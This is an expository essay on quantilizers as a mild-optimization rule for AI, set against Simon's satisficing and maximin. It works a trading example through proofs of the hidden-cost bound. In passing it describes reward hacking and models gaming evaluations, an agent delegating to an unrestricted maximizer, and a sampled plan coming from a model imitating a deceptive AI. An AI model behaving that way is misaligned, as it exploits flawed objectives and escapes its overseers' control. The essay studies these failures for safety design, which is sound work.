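# Quantilizers compared with Simon's satisficing and robust decision theory

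## The problem of a hidden cost, and one example for all the rules

A quantilizer is a proposed decision rule for AI systems. An agent that follows it starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would perform, keeps the top tenth or hundredth by score, and picks one of those at random instead of choosing the single highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Her paper appeared the next year in the proceedings of AAAI's workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Taylor was worried that the utility function, the score by which an agent ranks its options, rarely covers everything its writers care about. Economists, statisticians and engineers had worked on similar problems for decades and had developed several rules that resemble hers.

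### Why a high score can do harm

Taylor's example is an agent that has to make money on the stock market. Her abstract, which MIRI's *New paper* reprinted in November 2015 to announce the work, describes the agent as having no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. The agent's score counts profit but not market stability, so a strategy that earns slightly more and makes a crash much more likely ranks above a harmless one that earns slightly less.

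Regulators now worry about a similar problem. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in 2025 that AI trading strategies could lead firms into correlated positions and so amplify a shock. Treasury Today quotes a worse possibility from the Bank's report, that models might learn that market stress raises their profits and then act to make stress more likely. The crash in Taylor's example is a by-product, but these models would profit from the crash itself. The Bank was describing risks it foresees and did not report that any model had done this.

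In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the passage. This happens because losing some of a variable that has no weight in the score doesn't lower the score, so the optimizer will sacrifice any amount of it for the smallest gain in something that does count. A stronger optimizer finds more ways to do this, so the harm can grow with the agent's ability.

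*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how wrong a score must be before optimizing it causes harm. It uses a simple model in which the world has finitely many states and humans rate each one from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Humans give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the states in which one train turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. The agent's score matches the first three ratings but gives the crash 1.0. Someone checking states at random would find the score correct three times in four, but an agent that optimized it hard enough would crash the trains.

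Cross and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond junctions. A score is catastrophic if it drives human value to its minimum in the limit of strong optimization. When human ratings vary and no state earns a perfect 1, there is a catastrophic score that is wrong about only one state. When some states are perfect and human ratings take at least three levels, a catastrophic score has to underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one, so it needs one more error than there are perfect states. These results show that a catastrophic score can pass the check, but not that a typical flawed score is catastrophic. Cross and colleagues still take them as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimizes, and they name quantilizers as one design that does so.

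In today's language models, the gap usually looks milder. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on a flawed reward teaches a model to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, but seldom makes it collapse at its task. Early in training, high reward accompanies real quality. Later, on unfamiliar outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial features. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

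### What mild optimization asks for

One response is to write a better score. Another is mild optimization, which aims to build an agent that does the job well enough without pushing its score to extremes, so that flaws in the score matter less. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that puts in enough effort to achieve its goal fairly well with fairly high probability, using plans that are clever but not maximally clever. In the example on *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, an AI told to paint one car pink does so and then stops.

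A modest goal is not enough to get this behavior. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 still beats one that succeeds with probability 0.999, and there is always some further precaution to take. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has to produce exactly 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it has to make sure it counted correctly.

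A penalty on side effects has a similar problem. An agent maximizing a score that includes the penalty will work as hard as it can to drive the measured side effects toward zero, so it is likely to exploit even small flaws in the measure. *Mild optimization* therefore treats low impact and mildness as separate properties, both desirable. Mildness concerns how hard the agent searches, whatever the score contains.

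A mild agent must also treat causing extreme optimization elsewhere as a failure of mildness. An agent that merely avoids effort could fail this requirement, because the easiest way to get a task done may be to build a second, stronger optimizer and hand the work over to it.

For a long time nobody needed a theory of mild optimization. Taylor and colleagues say that many AI systems of 2016 were mild simply because they lacked resources and ability. Game designers limited the search depth of programs that were already too strong, such as chess programs, so that human players could enjoy the game.

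### The claim under examination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that AI systems should satisfice in the economist Herbert Simon's sense, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard. MIRI placed Taylor's rule in that tradition, describing quantilization in its announcement as "a formalization of the idea of 'satisficing'" with a bound on cost. If an agent picks at random from the top 10% of a trusted distribution, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of sampling from the distribution directly, or at most 100 times if it picks from the top 1%.

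Taylor herself soon described the relation differently, in a paper with colleagues that presents quantilization as an alternative to satisficing. A formalization of an idea should not be an alternative to it, so this is some evidence that the announcement was loosely worded. The paper also gives a reason for wanting an alternative. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physics allows, and a satisficer may accept that plan because it meets the standard.

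Even if the announcement is wrong about where the rule comes from, the cost bound could still be an old result from another family of methods. Taylor and colleagues justify quantilization by considering the worst cost function that still assigns a low expected cost to the average action. Maximin and robust optimization also plan against the worst case, and both are much older than 2015.

This matters more for quantilizers than it would for working software. MIRI itself warned that the rule depends heavily on the choice of distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. *Quantilization*, another LessWrong reference page, calls quantilizers more a theoretical tool than a practical design. If the contribution is mostly theoretical, it is fair to ask how much of the theory was new.

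### Five actions and a budget for harm

Suppose a trading agent can choose among five strategies, A to E. Human traders use A half the time and E once in a hundred trades. These frequencies are the base distribution, γ, a distribution over actions that someone trusts to be fairly safe on the whole. The agent also has an explicit score for each strategy, such as its expected profit, called the proxy utility, U.

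The proxy utility, U, may overstate an action's true value. The amount of the overstatement is the hidden cost, c, which is never negative, so the true value is U − c. Nobody knows the hidden cost of any particular action. The only assumption is that the average hidden cost of actions drawn from the base distribution is at most k, the cost budget. In the example, k is 0.3.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains the intuition behind such a budget by comparison with a good teacher, who may leave things out of the instructions but must then demonstrate the missing behavior properly. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey writes that people may forget to penalize some failures but should not overlook the ones they often commit themselves.

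*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a more everyday example of the same kind of trust. If a large heap of apples contains one rotten apple, a random pick is very likely safe, even if the person picking can't vouch for any particular apple. Someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple loses that protection.

Suppose an adversary chooses where the hidden cost falls, within the budget. The adversary can put a larger cost on a rare action than on a common one, because rare actions contribute less to the human average. Strategy E comes up in only 1% of human trades, so a hidden cost of 30 on E adds 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 to the average, which uses up the whole budget. Strategy A comes up so often that the same budget allows a cost of only 0.6 on it.

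What a decision rule stands to lose therefore depends on its probability ratio, p(a)/γ(a), which is how many times more often the rule picks an action than the base distribution does. The adversary does best by spending everything on the action with the highest ratio, and the loss is then k times that ratio. Subtracting it from the expected proxy utility gives the guaranteed value:

guaranteed value = (expected U under the rule) − k × (highest probability ratio)

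The table works this out for an agent that commits to one strategy and picks it every time.

| Action | Base probability | Proxy utility | Probability ratio if always picked | Largest hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 3.3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0.15 | 8 | 6.7 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 0.04 | 10 | 25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| E | 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 30 | −10 |

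An agent that imitates the human traders by sampling from the base distribution has an expected proxy utility of 4.3. Its probability ratio is 1 for every action, so it can lose at most the budget, and its guaranteed value is 4.0. A maximizer always picks E and scores 20, but its guaranteed value is −10, the worst in the table. Always picking C guarantees 6, which is more than imitation guarantees, and a suitable random mixture of actions guarantees even more.

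The maximizer gets −10 only in the worst case. If the hidden cost were spread evenly, at 0.3 per strategy, it would get 19.7. An expected-value reasoner could therefore object to assuming an adversary. Suppose the whole budget falls on E with probability w, and otherwise neither C nor E has any hidden cost. Then E is worth 20 − 30w on average and C is worth 8, so E is the better choice whenever w is below 0.4.

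That objection is sound for anyone who can defend a number for w. But a hidden cost is by definition something the designers failed to write down, so they are badly placed to say how likely it is to affect a strategy that people hardly ever try. There is also some reason to expect worse of E than of the others, because an action can get an unusually high proxy utility when the proxy is unusually wrong about it, as with the crash at the railway junction. Using the guaranteed value requires no probabilities over hidden costs, but it is pessimistic. Whether that pessimism is acceptable depends on how low the guaranteed value would be in practice.

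### Four tests for a family resemblance

Two decision rules can sound alike but have little in common, so it helps to ask four questions about any rule that looks like a quantilizer.

We can calculate whether two rules make the same choices by applying each to the five actions. Even if neither rule always chooses E, one may choose C every time while the other spreads its choices over C, D and E.

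We need to check whether a rule gives the same guarantee, because it can choose well in the example without guaranteeing anything under the worst hidden cost the budget allows. The size of the guarantee also matters, and here we can compare it across rules by the guaranteed value.

A bound that another field derived from different premises may be a different result from the quantilizer's guarantee, even if the formulas look similar. The quantilizer's guarantee is a theorem that assumes a cost budget and a proxy utility that does not understate an action's true value by an unlimited amount. Carey shows that if true values can exceed the proxy without limit, the best guarantee comes from plain imitation or plain maximization, depending on whether losses are limited.

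Simon's paper on satisficing, as cited by Taylor and colleagues, is from 1956. Taylor's first post on the cost bound is dated September 28, 2015, in the listing on *Quantilization*. An earlier rule has priority over the quantilizer only if it makes the same choices or has the same guarantee.

A result that is not new can still be worth restating. Carey notes that researchers in model-based planning independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 but did not analyze in much detail why it succeeds. A theorem from another field would have helped them if someone had stated it in terms they could recognize.

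## The quantilizer and its bound on hidden cost

Taylor's rule has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility and collects them from the top down until their combined base probability reaches q. It then picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the base distribution. With q = 1, it collects every action and so samples from the whole base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

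In the trading example, strategies C, D and E together make up 20% of human trades. A 0.2-quantilizer therefore never picks A or B, and it picks the other three five times as often as human traders do: C 75% of the time, D 20% and E 5%. Its expected proxy utility is 0.75 × 8 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 9, about twice that of imitation.

### Weights and ties

A quantilizer chooses at random in proportion to the base distribution, which is easy to misread as choosing with equal chances. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes quantilizers as choosing randomly from the top percentile of actions by expected value, without mentioning a base distribution. An agent that gave C, D and E equal chances would pick E a third of the time, which is 33 times as often as people do. Its expected proxy utility would rise to 12.7, but the worst hidden cost would reduce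 that by 10, leaving a guaranteed value of only 2.7.

Proportional sampling also prevents an agent from making E more likely to be chosen by inventing trivial variations on it. If every action counted equally, a thousand variations with the same high score would fill the top of the ranking and crowd out C and D. Under the base distribution, their combined probability is still only 1%, the share of trades in which humans do anything like E.

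The base probabilities of the collected actions rarely add up to exactly q. With q = 0.1, E and D use up 0.05, so only a third of C's 0.15 is included. The agent picks E 10% of the time, D 40%, and C the remaining 50%. If C were really two strategies with the same score, one twice as common as the other, Taylor's definition would divide that 50% between them two to one. Carey lets tied actions be ranked in any order, which doesn't change the expected proxy utility.

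Written out, the probability p(a) of an action a falls under one of three cases:

- If a and everything that scores at least as well have a combined base probability below q, then p(a) = γ(a)/q.
- If the actions that score strictly better than a already have a base probability above q, then p(a) = 0.
- Otherwise a sits on the boundary, and it shares what is left with any tied actions, in proportion to γ.

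In every case p(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. This is obvious for the first two cases. It also holds for a boundary action, because the boundary group has enough base probability to bring the total to q, and the agent uses only as much of that probability as it needs. The quantilizer's guarantee follows from this cap on p(a) alone.

### Why the cost is at most 1/q times the human average

To find the expected hidden cost, multiply each action's cost by the chance of picking it and add up the results. Replacing each p(a) with its cap γ(a)/q can only make the total larger:

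Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ k/q

The last sum is the average hidden cost of actions drawn from the base distribution, which is at most k by assumption. The inequality on the left requires hidden costs that are never negative, because giving a larger weight to an action with a negative cost would lower the total.

The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful, and it doesn't use the proxy utility. A 0.2-quantilizer with a worthless proxy utility would therefore still cause at most five times the human average of hidden harm. A better proxy utility improves the agent's results but doesn't change the bound.

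The same proof limits how often the agent does any particular kind of thing. If every action of that kind has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability that the agent takes an action of that kind. If one human trader in a million would hand the account over to an unrestricted maximizer, a 0.2-quantilizer will do so at most five times in a million, even if that action has the highest score. MIRI used this bound to answer the worry that a mild agent might build a maximizer to do its work, which can be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

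The bound is also tight. For the 0.2-quantilizer, an adversary with a budget of 0.3 could put a hidden cost of 30 on E, which the agent picks 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.5. A hidden cost of 7.5 on D, picked 20% of the time, or 2 on C, picked 75% of the time, would produce the same expected loss. The three options are equally damaging because the agent raises the probability of each strategy by the same factor. A hidden cost on A or B would add nothing to the loss, since the agent never picks them.

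### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all rules whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every cost function.

To prove it, suppose a rule has this property but picks some action x with probability p(x) greater than γ(x)/q. Let the cost be 1/γ(x) for x and zero for every other action. The base distribution picks x with probability γ(x), so its expected cost is 1. The rule's expected cost is p(x)/γ(x), which is more than 1/q. This contradicts the property, so any rule with this guarantee must pick each action x with probability at most γ(x)/q.

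The quantilizer is the rule that maximizes expected proxy utility under the cap. If a rule gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, moving probability to the higher-scoring action raises the expected score. When no such move is left, the highest-scoring action is at its cap, followed by the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

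Always picking C, for example, gives a score of 8 at a probability ratio of 6.7. The 0.2-quantilizer has a lower ratio, 5, and a higher score, 9. It can pick C at most 5 times as often as humans do, which is 75% of the time, and it picks strategies that score better than C the other 25%.

Any rule at all has some highest probability ratio, and a quantilizer with that ratio as its 1/q scores at least as well for the same worst-case cost. So the rule with the best guaranteed value is always a quantilizer, and the designers need to search over only one number. (This is a maximin problem, in which the designers choose the rule whose worst case is best.)

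Rules that commit to a single action do much worse when there are very many actions. Carey points out that when actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so an adversary can put an unlimited cost on whichever one the agent chooses without using any of the budget. This applies to agents that add an imitation reward to the proxy utility and take the action with the best total, because they still pick one action every time, though the imitation term may steer them to a more ordinary one.

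### Choosing q from the budget

A smaller q raises both the expected proxy utility and the worst-case hidden cost. With a cost budget of 0.3, five settings compare as follows.

| q | Chance of picking A / B / C / D / E (%) | Expected proxy utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 30 / 15 / 4 / 1 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 60 / 30 / 8 / 2 | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
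| 0.2 | 0 / 0 / 75 / 20 / 5 | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 80 / 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The best of these is q = 0.2, and no value in between does better. The guaranteed value is the sum of γ(a) × U(a) over the collected actions, minus k, all divided by q. As with an average, collecting another action raises this value whenever the action's score is above it. With E alone, the guaranteed value is −10. D scores 10, so adding it raises the value to 6. C scores 8, so adding it raises the value to 7.5. B scores only 5, so the agent should stop before adding it.

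The same calculation gives the best setting for other budgets. The agent should pick E every time if k is below 0.1, use q = 0.05 if k is between 0.1 and 0.2, q = 0.2 between 0.2 and 0.8, and q = 0.5 between 0.8 and 2.3. Above 2.3 it should imitate. If the agent can also do nothing, at a value of 0, it should do nothing once k passes 4.3, because even imitation no longer has a positive guarantee.

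These ranges are fairly wide, so a moderate error in k does little damage. Designers who assume k is 0.3 when it is 0.6 will still choose the best q, though their guaranteed value is 6 instead of 7.5. But if k is really 3, ten times what they assumed, the 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed value is −6, while imitation still guarantees 1.3.

Large errors of that kind are easy to make. The natural way to estimate k is to average the unscored harm that human traders cause, but a record of 10,000 trades will probably contain no event that happens once in 100,000 trades. If such an event has a hidden cost of 30,000, it adds 0.3 to the true average but most likely nothing to the recorded one.

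### When hidden effects can be good

The analysis so far assumes that the proxy utility never understates an action's true value. Carey drops this assumption in his "robust reward problem". There, an action's true value is its proxy utility plus an implicit reward that nobody has written down, which may be positive or negative. Human demonstrations are "k-adequate" if the average implicit reward under them is at least −k. The agent should do as well as possible under the worst implicit reward for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

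If the implicit reward can never be positive, this is the same as Taylor's problem. Allowing positive values, or hidden benefits, helps the adversary because the budget then limits only the net average. A benefit on a common action can offset a much larger harm on a rare one.

Say a hidden benefit can be at most b. Carey extends Taylor's theorems to this case, and a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, which becomes:

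guaranteed value = (expected U) − (k + b)/q + b

A possible benefit of b therefore affects the choice of q in the same way as adding b to the cost budget. With k = 0.3 and b = 1, the best q rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the 0.2-quantilizer's guaranteed value drops from 7.5 to 3.5, below imitation's 4.0. When b exceeds 2, imitation is best.

If hidden benefits have no limit, imitation is the only rule with any guarantee. If A has a hidden benefit of 1 and E a hidden harm of 50, the two cancel for human traders, who pick A half the time and E once in a hundred trades. The 0.2-quantilizer never picks A and picks E five times as often, so it loses 2.5 per trade on average. If both effects are a million times larger, the humans still break even, while the quantilizer loses 2.5 million. The same method can produce unlimited losses for any rule that departs from the base distribution, because such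 a rule must pick some action more often than people do and another less often.

Maximization also wins when hidden benefits are unlimited but no single action can have a hidden harm above some limit, say 10. The adversary can then put the full harm of 10 on C, D and E and offset it in the human average with benefits on A and B. The 0.2-quantilizer gets 9 − 10 = −1, while a maximizer gets 20 − 10 = 10. Both suffer the full harm, so the one with the higher score does better. Imitation still guarantees 4.0, so it beats maximization once the limit on harm exceeds 16. Carey proves that no quantilizer between imitation and maximization beats both.

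This matters because, as MIRI warned, ordinary actions may have very large effects, both good and bad. A trade might set off a long chain of events that does great good or great harm, with the two roughly canceling across all the trades people make. A human trader can't tell the harmful trades from the beneficial ones, but a very capable agent might, or the harmful ones might happen to score higher. If the designers count only the harms, k becomes huge and the bound is useless. If they count the net effect instead, they must allow for large hidden benefits, and the guarantee no longer holds, for the reason above.

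The assumption is easier to defend for narrow tasks whose effects soon die out. Even for those tasks, designers need to believe that the agent won't do fewer of the things that have large but unnoticed benefits. For an agent with wide freedom to act over a long time, it seems more realistic to assume that good and bad effects are both unlimited, and under that assumption the theory favors imitation.

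### Finding a base distribution to trust

In the trading example, the base distribution comes from a table of human frequencies, but nobody has such a table for most tasks. One could give every possible action the same probability, but almost all random actions are useless. A household robot that sends random signals to its motors will twitch, and only a tiny fraction of those signals would make coffee. To get any coffee, the designers would need a very small q, and the bound of 1/q would then allow an enormous multiple of the base cost.

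Human behavior is a much better starting point. Suppose people steer the robot by joystick and make coffee successfully half the time. If successes score higher than failures, a 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts always succeeds, and its expected hidden cost is at most four times theirs.

With modern AI, an obvious way to get such a distribution is to train a model to predict what people do. One objection is that a very good predictor leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model assigns a 97% probability to the trader picking C this morning, all the other strategies together have a base probability of 3%, and a 0.2-quantilizer will pick C at least 85% of the time. With a perfect predictor, the quantilizer just imitates the trader. A poor predictor leaves more room, but the spread then reflects the model's uncertainty more than variety in what people do.

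One reply is that people often fail to take a plan because it never occurred to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore use the predictor to estimate what the person would do if the options came in a different order, the room were slightly warmer, or a random word had just come to mind, and pool the predictions. This brings back some variety, most of which should be harmless. It can go wrong when the change matters to the decision, such as varying the temperature when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Another suggestion is to drop the human model and give lower-impact actions higher base probability, but that needs a good measure of impact.

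*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model trained on human text. The designers could prompt it to continue as a good person describing how they intend to do the task, sample many continuations and keep one of the best. But the prompt also fits people who only believe they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person improves the results but increases the potential harm, since the model may write as a biologist whose invention accidentally makes it easier to engineer pandemics. With enough samples, the best-looking plan could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI posing as a biologist.

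In a reply under that post, one reader called the unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering. The proof supports this view, because the factor of 1/q multiplies whatever hidden cost the base distribution has, and a large language model's training text contains plenty of behavior that nobody would want from an agent. The same reader saw quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that search freely for high scores, not as a way to make a generative model safer than it already is.

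A learned distribution can also differ from the human one. Suppose the predictor gives E a probability of 2% when the true figure is 1%. A 0.2-quantilizer then picks E 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as people do instead of five. If the predictor overstates an action's probability by a factor r, the quantilizer can pick that action up to r/q times as often as people do. The predictor may also give a small probability to something no human trader would ever do, because it can't rule it out. Then r is infinite, and the human cost budget sets no limit on the harm.

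*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related problem. Developers commonly train language models with a penalty on KL divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio, to keep them close to a base model that only predicts text. The paper proves that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, this penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Experiments on a fine-tuned language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice, although current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. A quantilizer's cap is stricter than this penalty because it limits every probability ratio, not just the average. But the cap is also relative to the predictor, so the added strictness doesn't help with actions that the predictor wrongly treats as possible. The paper proposes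 replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

### How much a quantilizer can achieve

Critics have also argued that a quantilizer amounts to a familiar and unpromising design, an optimizer that can output only a limited number of bits. If q = 1/2ⁿ, about one in 2ⁿ randomly drawn strategies falls in the top fraction q. In a fixed list of random draws, the first such strategy should therefore appear around position 2ⁿ, which takes roughly n bits to write down, so an optimizer allowed about n bits could name a strategy as good as the quantilizer's. Conversely, any strategy that takes n bits to specify makes up roughly one in 2ⁿ random strategies, so a quantilizer with about that q does as well as the limited optimizer. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling AI systems by restricting their inputs and outputs and were not satisfied,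 so on this argument they should not be satisfied with quantilizers.

The equivalence holds up to a constant number of bits, but the conclusion depends on the base distribution being random strategies. If the base distribution is human joystick movements, a 0.25-quantilizer is equivalent to an imitator of humans plus an optimizer that supplies two bits, enough to choose among four human-like attempts. Two bits sent directly to the motors would not be enough to make coffee. How dangerous a few bits are depends on the options they select from, so trusting the base distribution means trusting the options it supplies.

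Jermyn points out, however, that a quantilizer adds few bits of optimization for the computation it needs. A 0.01-quantilizer gains about 6.6 bits over its base distribution and has to examine roughly 100 samples for each action. Gaining 20 bits would take about a million samples. Jermyn suspects that developers would get more from the same computing power by training a bigger model for longer.

The simplest approximation is to draw N samples and take the best. An action's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its base probability, so choosing the best of five sampled trades meets the same cap as a 0.2-quantilizer. It scores lower because sometimes all five draws are A or B. In the example, its expected proxy utility is about 7.9 and its guaranteed value about 6.4, compared with 9 and 7.5 for the exact quantilizer.

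The cap itself imposes a harder limit. If one human attempt in a million would succeed at some task, no rule that caps the probability ratio at 1/q can succeed more than 1/q times as often. A 90% chance of success therefore requires a ratio of at least 900,000, which raises the bound on hidden cost to at least 900,000 times the human average. People build a powerful AI to do things that humans almost never manage, such as curing cancer, and a rule that stays close to what humans do can't do those things reliably.

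By the same arithmetic, the rule makes sense for tasks at which people succeed far more often than they cause disasters. The ratio between the two frequencies is important, and neither matters much on its own. Suppose people succeed once in 1,000 attempts and cause a disaster once in 10 million. A 0.001-quantilizer could then succeed every time, with at most one chance in 10,000 of disaster.

MIRI mentioned a variant called targeted-impact quantilization that might ease this trade-off. The designers would require the agent to have a low impact only in a restricted domain, rather than overall, hoping to gain more of the benefits of maximizing than of its costs. Jermyn could not see how this would improve on ordinary quantilization, because the resulting procedure looked the same.

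*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects the rule because conservative optimization restricts the agent's planning and execution everywhere, which significantly reduces performance. It judges that the safety benefit is unlikely to justify this loss, but the passage is short and gives no measurements. In the trading example, moving from the maximizer to the 0.2-quantilizer cuts the expected proxy utility from 20 to 9. How much true utility this sacrifices depends on how much of the 20 reflected true utility in the first place.

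### Why the top stays in

People new to the rule often ask why it keeps the very highest-scoring actions. If extreme scores are suspicious, the agent could instead sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the action at the 99th.

Under the assumptions of the proof, leaving out E makes the guarantee worse. C and D together make up 19% of human trades, so if the agent samples only those two, the probability ratio rises slightly to 5.3 and the expected proxy utility falls to 8.4. The guaranteed value is then 6.8 instead of 7.5. Adding a little of B to keep the ratio at 5 gives 6.75. Removing E doesn't help because the adversary can put the cost on C or D instead. Always choosing the action at one fixed percentile is worse still, because the adversary can put all the cost on that action. For example, always picking D guarantees only 2.5.

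The suggestion makes sense for someone who knows more than the cost budget. If the designers have reason to think E's score is inflated by 15, they should subtract 15 from it. E then scores 5, and the quantilizer drops it without any special rule. If they know the full distribution of the errors in the score, they can work out which percentile has the highest expected true value and always choose the action at that percentile. But that calculation can be sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions, and designers who knew the distributions well would have less need for a quantilizer.

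Other kinds of knowledge also undermine the optimality proof. The cost function in that proof assigns a high cost to one action and none to similar actions, which is often implausible. Suppose strategies D and E are so similar that their hidden costs must be equal. Together they make up 5% of trades, so a budget of 0.3 allows a cost of at most 6 on each. A maximizer that always picks E then has a guaranteed value of 14, compared with 7.5 for the 0.2-quantilizer. One proposal is therefore to guard only against cost functions that a learning algorithm could represent and find, and to train the agent and its adversary together. The result might be easier to build and less cautious, but its guarantee would cover only the costs that the algorithm can learn.

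### When every high score is harmful

Sometimes, also, no choice of q works well. If q is too large, the agent lets in too many mediocre actions, and if it is too small, every action left in the top fraction may have a high hidden cost. Sometimes the only way to score well is to do harm. For example, if C, D and E each have a hidden cost of 20, the 0.2-quantilizer's true expected value is 9 − 20 = −11.

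This doesn't contradict the theorem. A cost of 20 on a fifth of all human trades means an average of 4, so the budget of 0.3 was wrong. With k = 4, designers using the procedure for choosing q would have chosen imitation. But designers who don't know the hidden costs have no sure way of noticing the mistake. The failure is mainly due to the score, which is so bad that it would mislead any agent that tried to raise it.

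An alternative design keeps every action whose score is within some percentage of the best, instead of keeping a fixed fraction of the base distribution. This excludes mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only actions with high hidden costs remain. In the example, keeping scores within 10% of the maximum leaves only E, with a guaranteed value of −10. Keeping those within 50% leaves D and E, with a guaranteed value of 6. How much base probability the agent samples from depends on the gaps between scores, so the designers no longer control the bound directly.

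Another remedy is to arrange the task so that a safe way of scoring well exists. For example, an AI could have the goal of making one paperclip, with its score capped at one, in a workshop that has tools for melting and stretching steel. Making the paperclip in the ordinary way would then score about as high as possible. Many similar, harmless plans would probably score nearly as well, so the top of the distribution should contain plenty of them. The designers would have to judge whether a safe plan exists, but they have good reason to think so if they could make the paperclip with those tools themselves.

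## Simon's satisficing: stopping at the first acceptable option

A quantilizer's choice depends on where the top fraction of its options begins, so it needs rough estimates of how a great many actions score before it picks one. Herbert Simon wanted to describe people who can't compare that many options. They consider options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough.

### A rule for people who cannot compute the best

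Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a chooser who knows every option and its possible outcomes, and can rank all the outcomes consistently. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this chooser with one whose information and computing power are as limited as those of real people and animals. He saw no evidence that people can do the required calculations in any complex choice, let alone that they do.

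Simon listed three classical rules that require too much of the chooser: maximize expected payoff, take the highest payoff when results are certain, or use maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case payoff. The quantilizer's optimality proof uses maximin reasoning, so in this respect the quantilizer belongs with the theories Simon wanted to move away from.

Simon's main simplification was to give every result one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might treat any offer below $15,000 as unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. Two values may also approximate the real payoff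 well enough if each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the last.

The chooser first identifies a set of satisfactory results, then looks for an option that can lead only to results in that set. If the search succeeds, a satisfactory result is certain, provided the chooser is right about what the option can lead to and what counts as satisfactory.

Simon tried this on chess. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. A player who looks only for a clearly won position can start from a promising move, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils it. In each of two middle-game positions, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

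Satisficing also works when a choice has several aspects with no common measure, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The chooser sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. A trading firm could likewise require a minimum profit and set a limit on market disruption. That limit would rule out the crash in Taylor's example, but the firm can't set limits on harms it hasn't thought of.

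The main difference in assumptions between Simon and Taylor is that Simon did not consider a chooser whose standard is wrong in a way that a better search makes more harmful. He did complain that the classical scheme leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and he noted that people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten some, but his remedy was to gather more information. His guarantee therefore covers only the payoff the chooser can see. In the trading example, C, D and E all have a proxy utility of at least 7, so any of them meets a standard of 7, even if its true value is −10. Robust satisficing, a later method, measures how wrong a model can be before an option drops below the standard.

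### A standard that moves

There may be no satisfactory option, or there may be many. Simon handled both cases by letting the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A chooser can also keep the same standard and search more widely, and Simon called people more persistent the more they did this. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They disliked it and kept trying to invent options that depended less on the uncertain event, although the problem didn't allow any.

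In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for the house seller. Each day, this price equals the average the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers and acting optimally from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, for an average of $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $10,000, which raises the expected price to about $16,700, so on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000.

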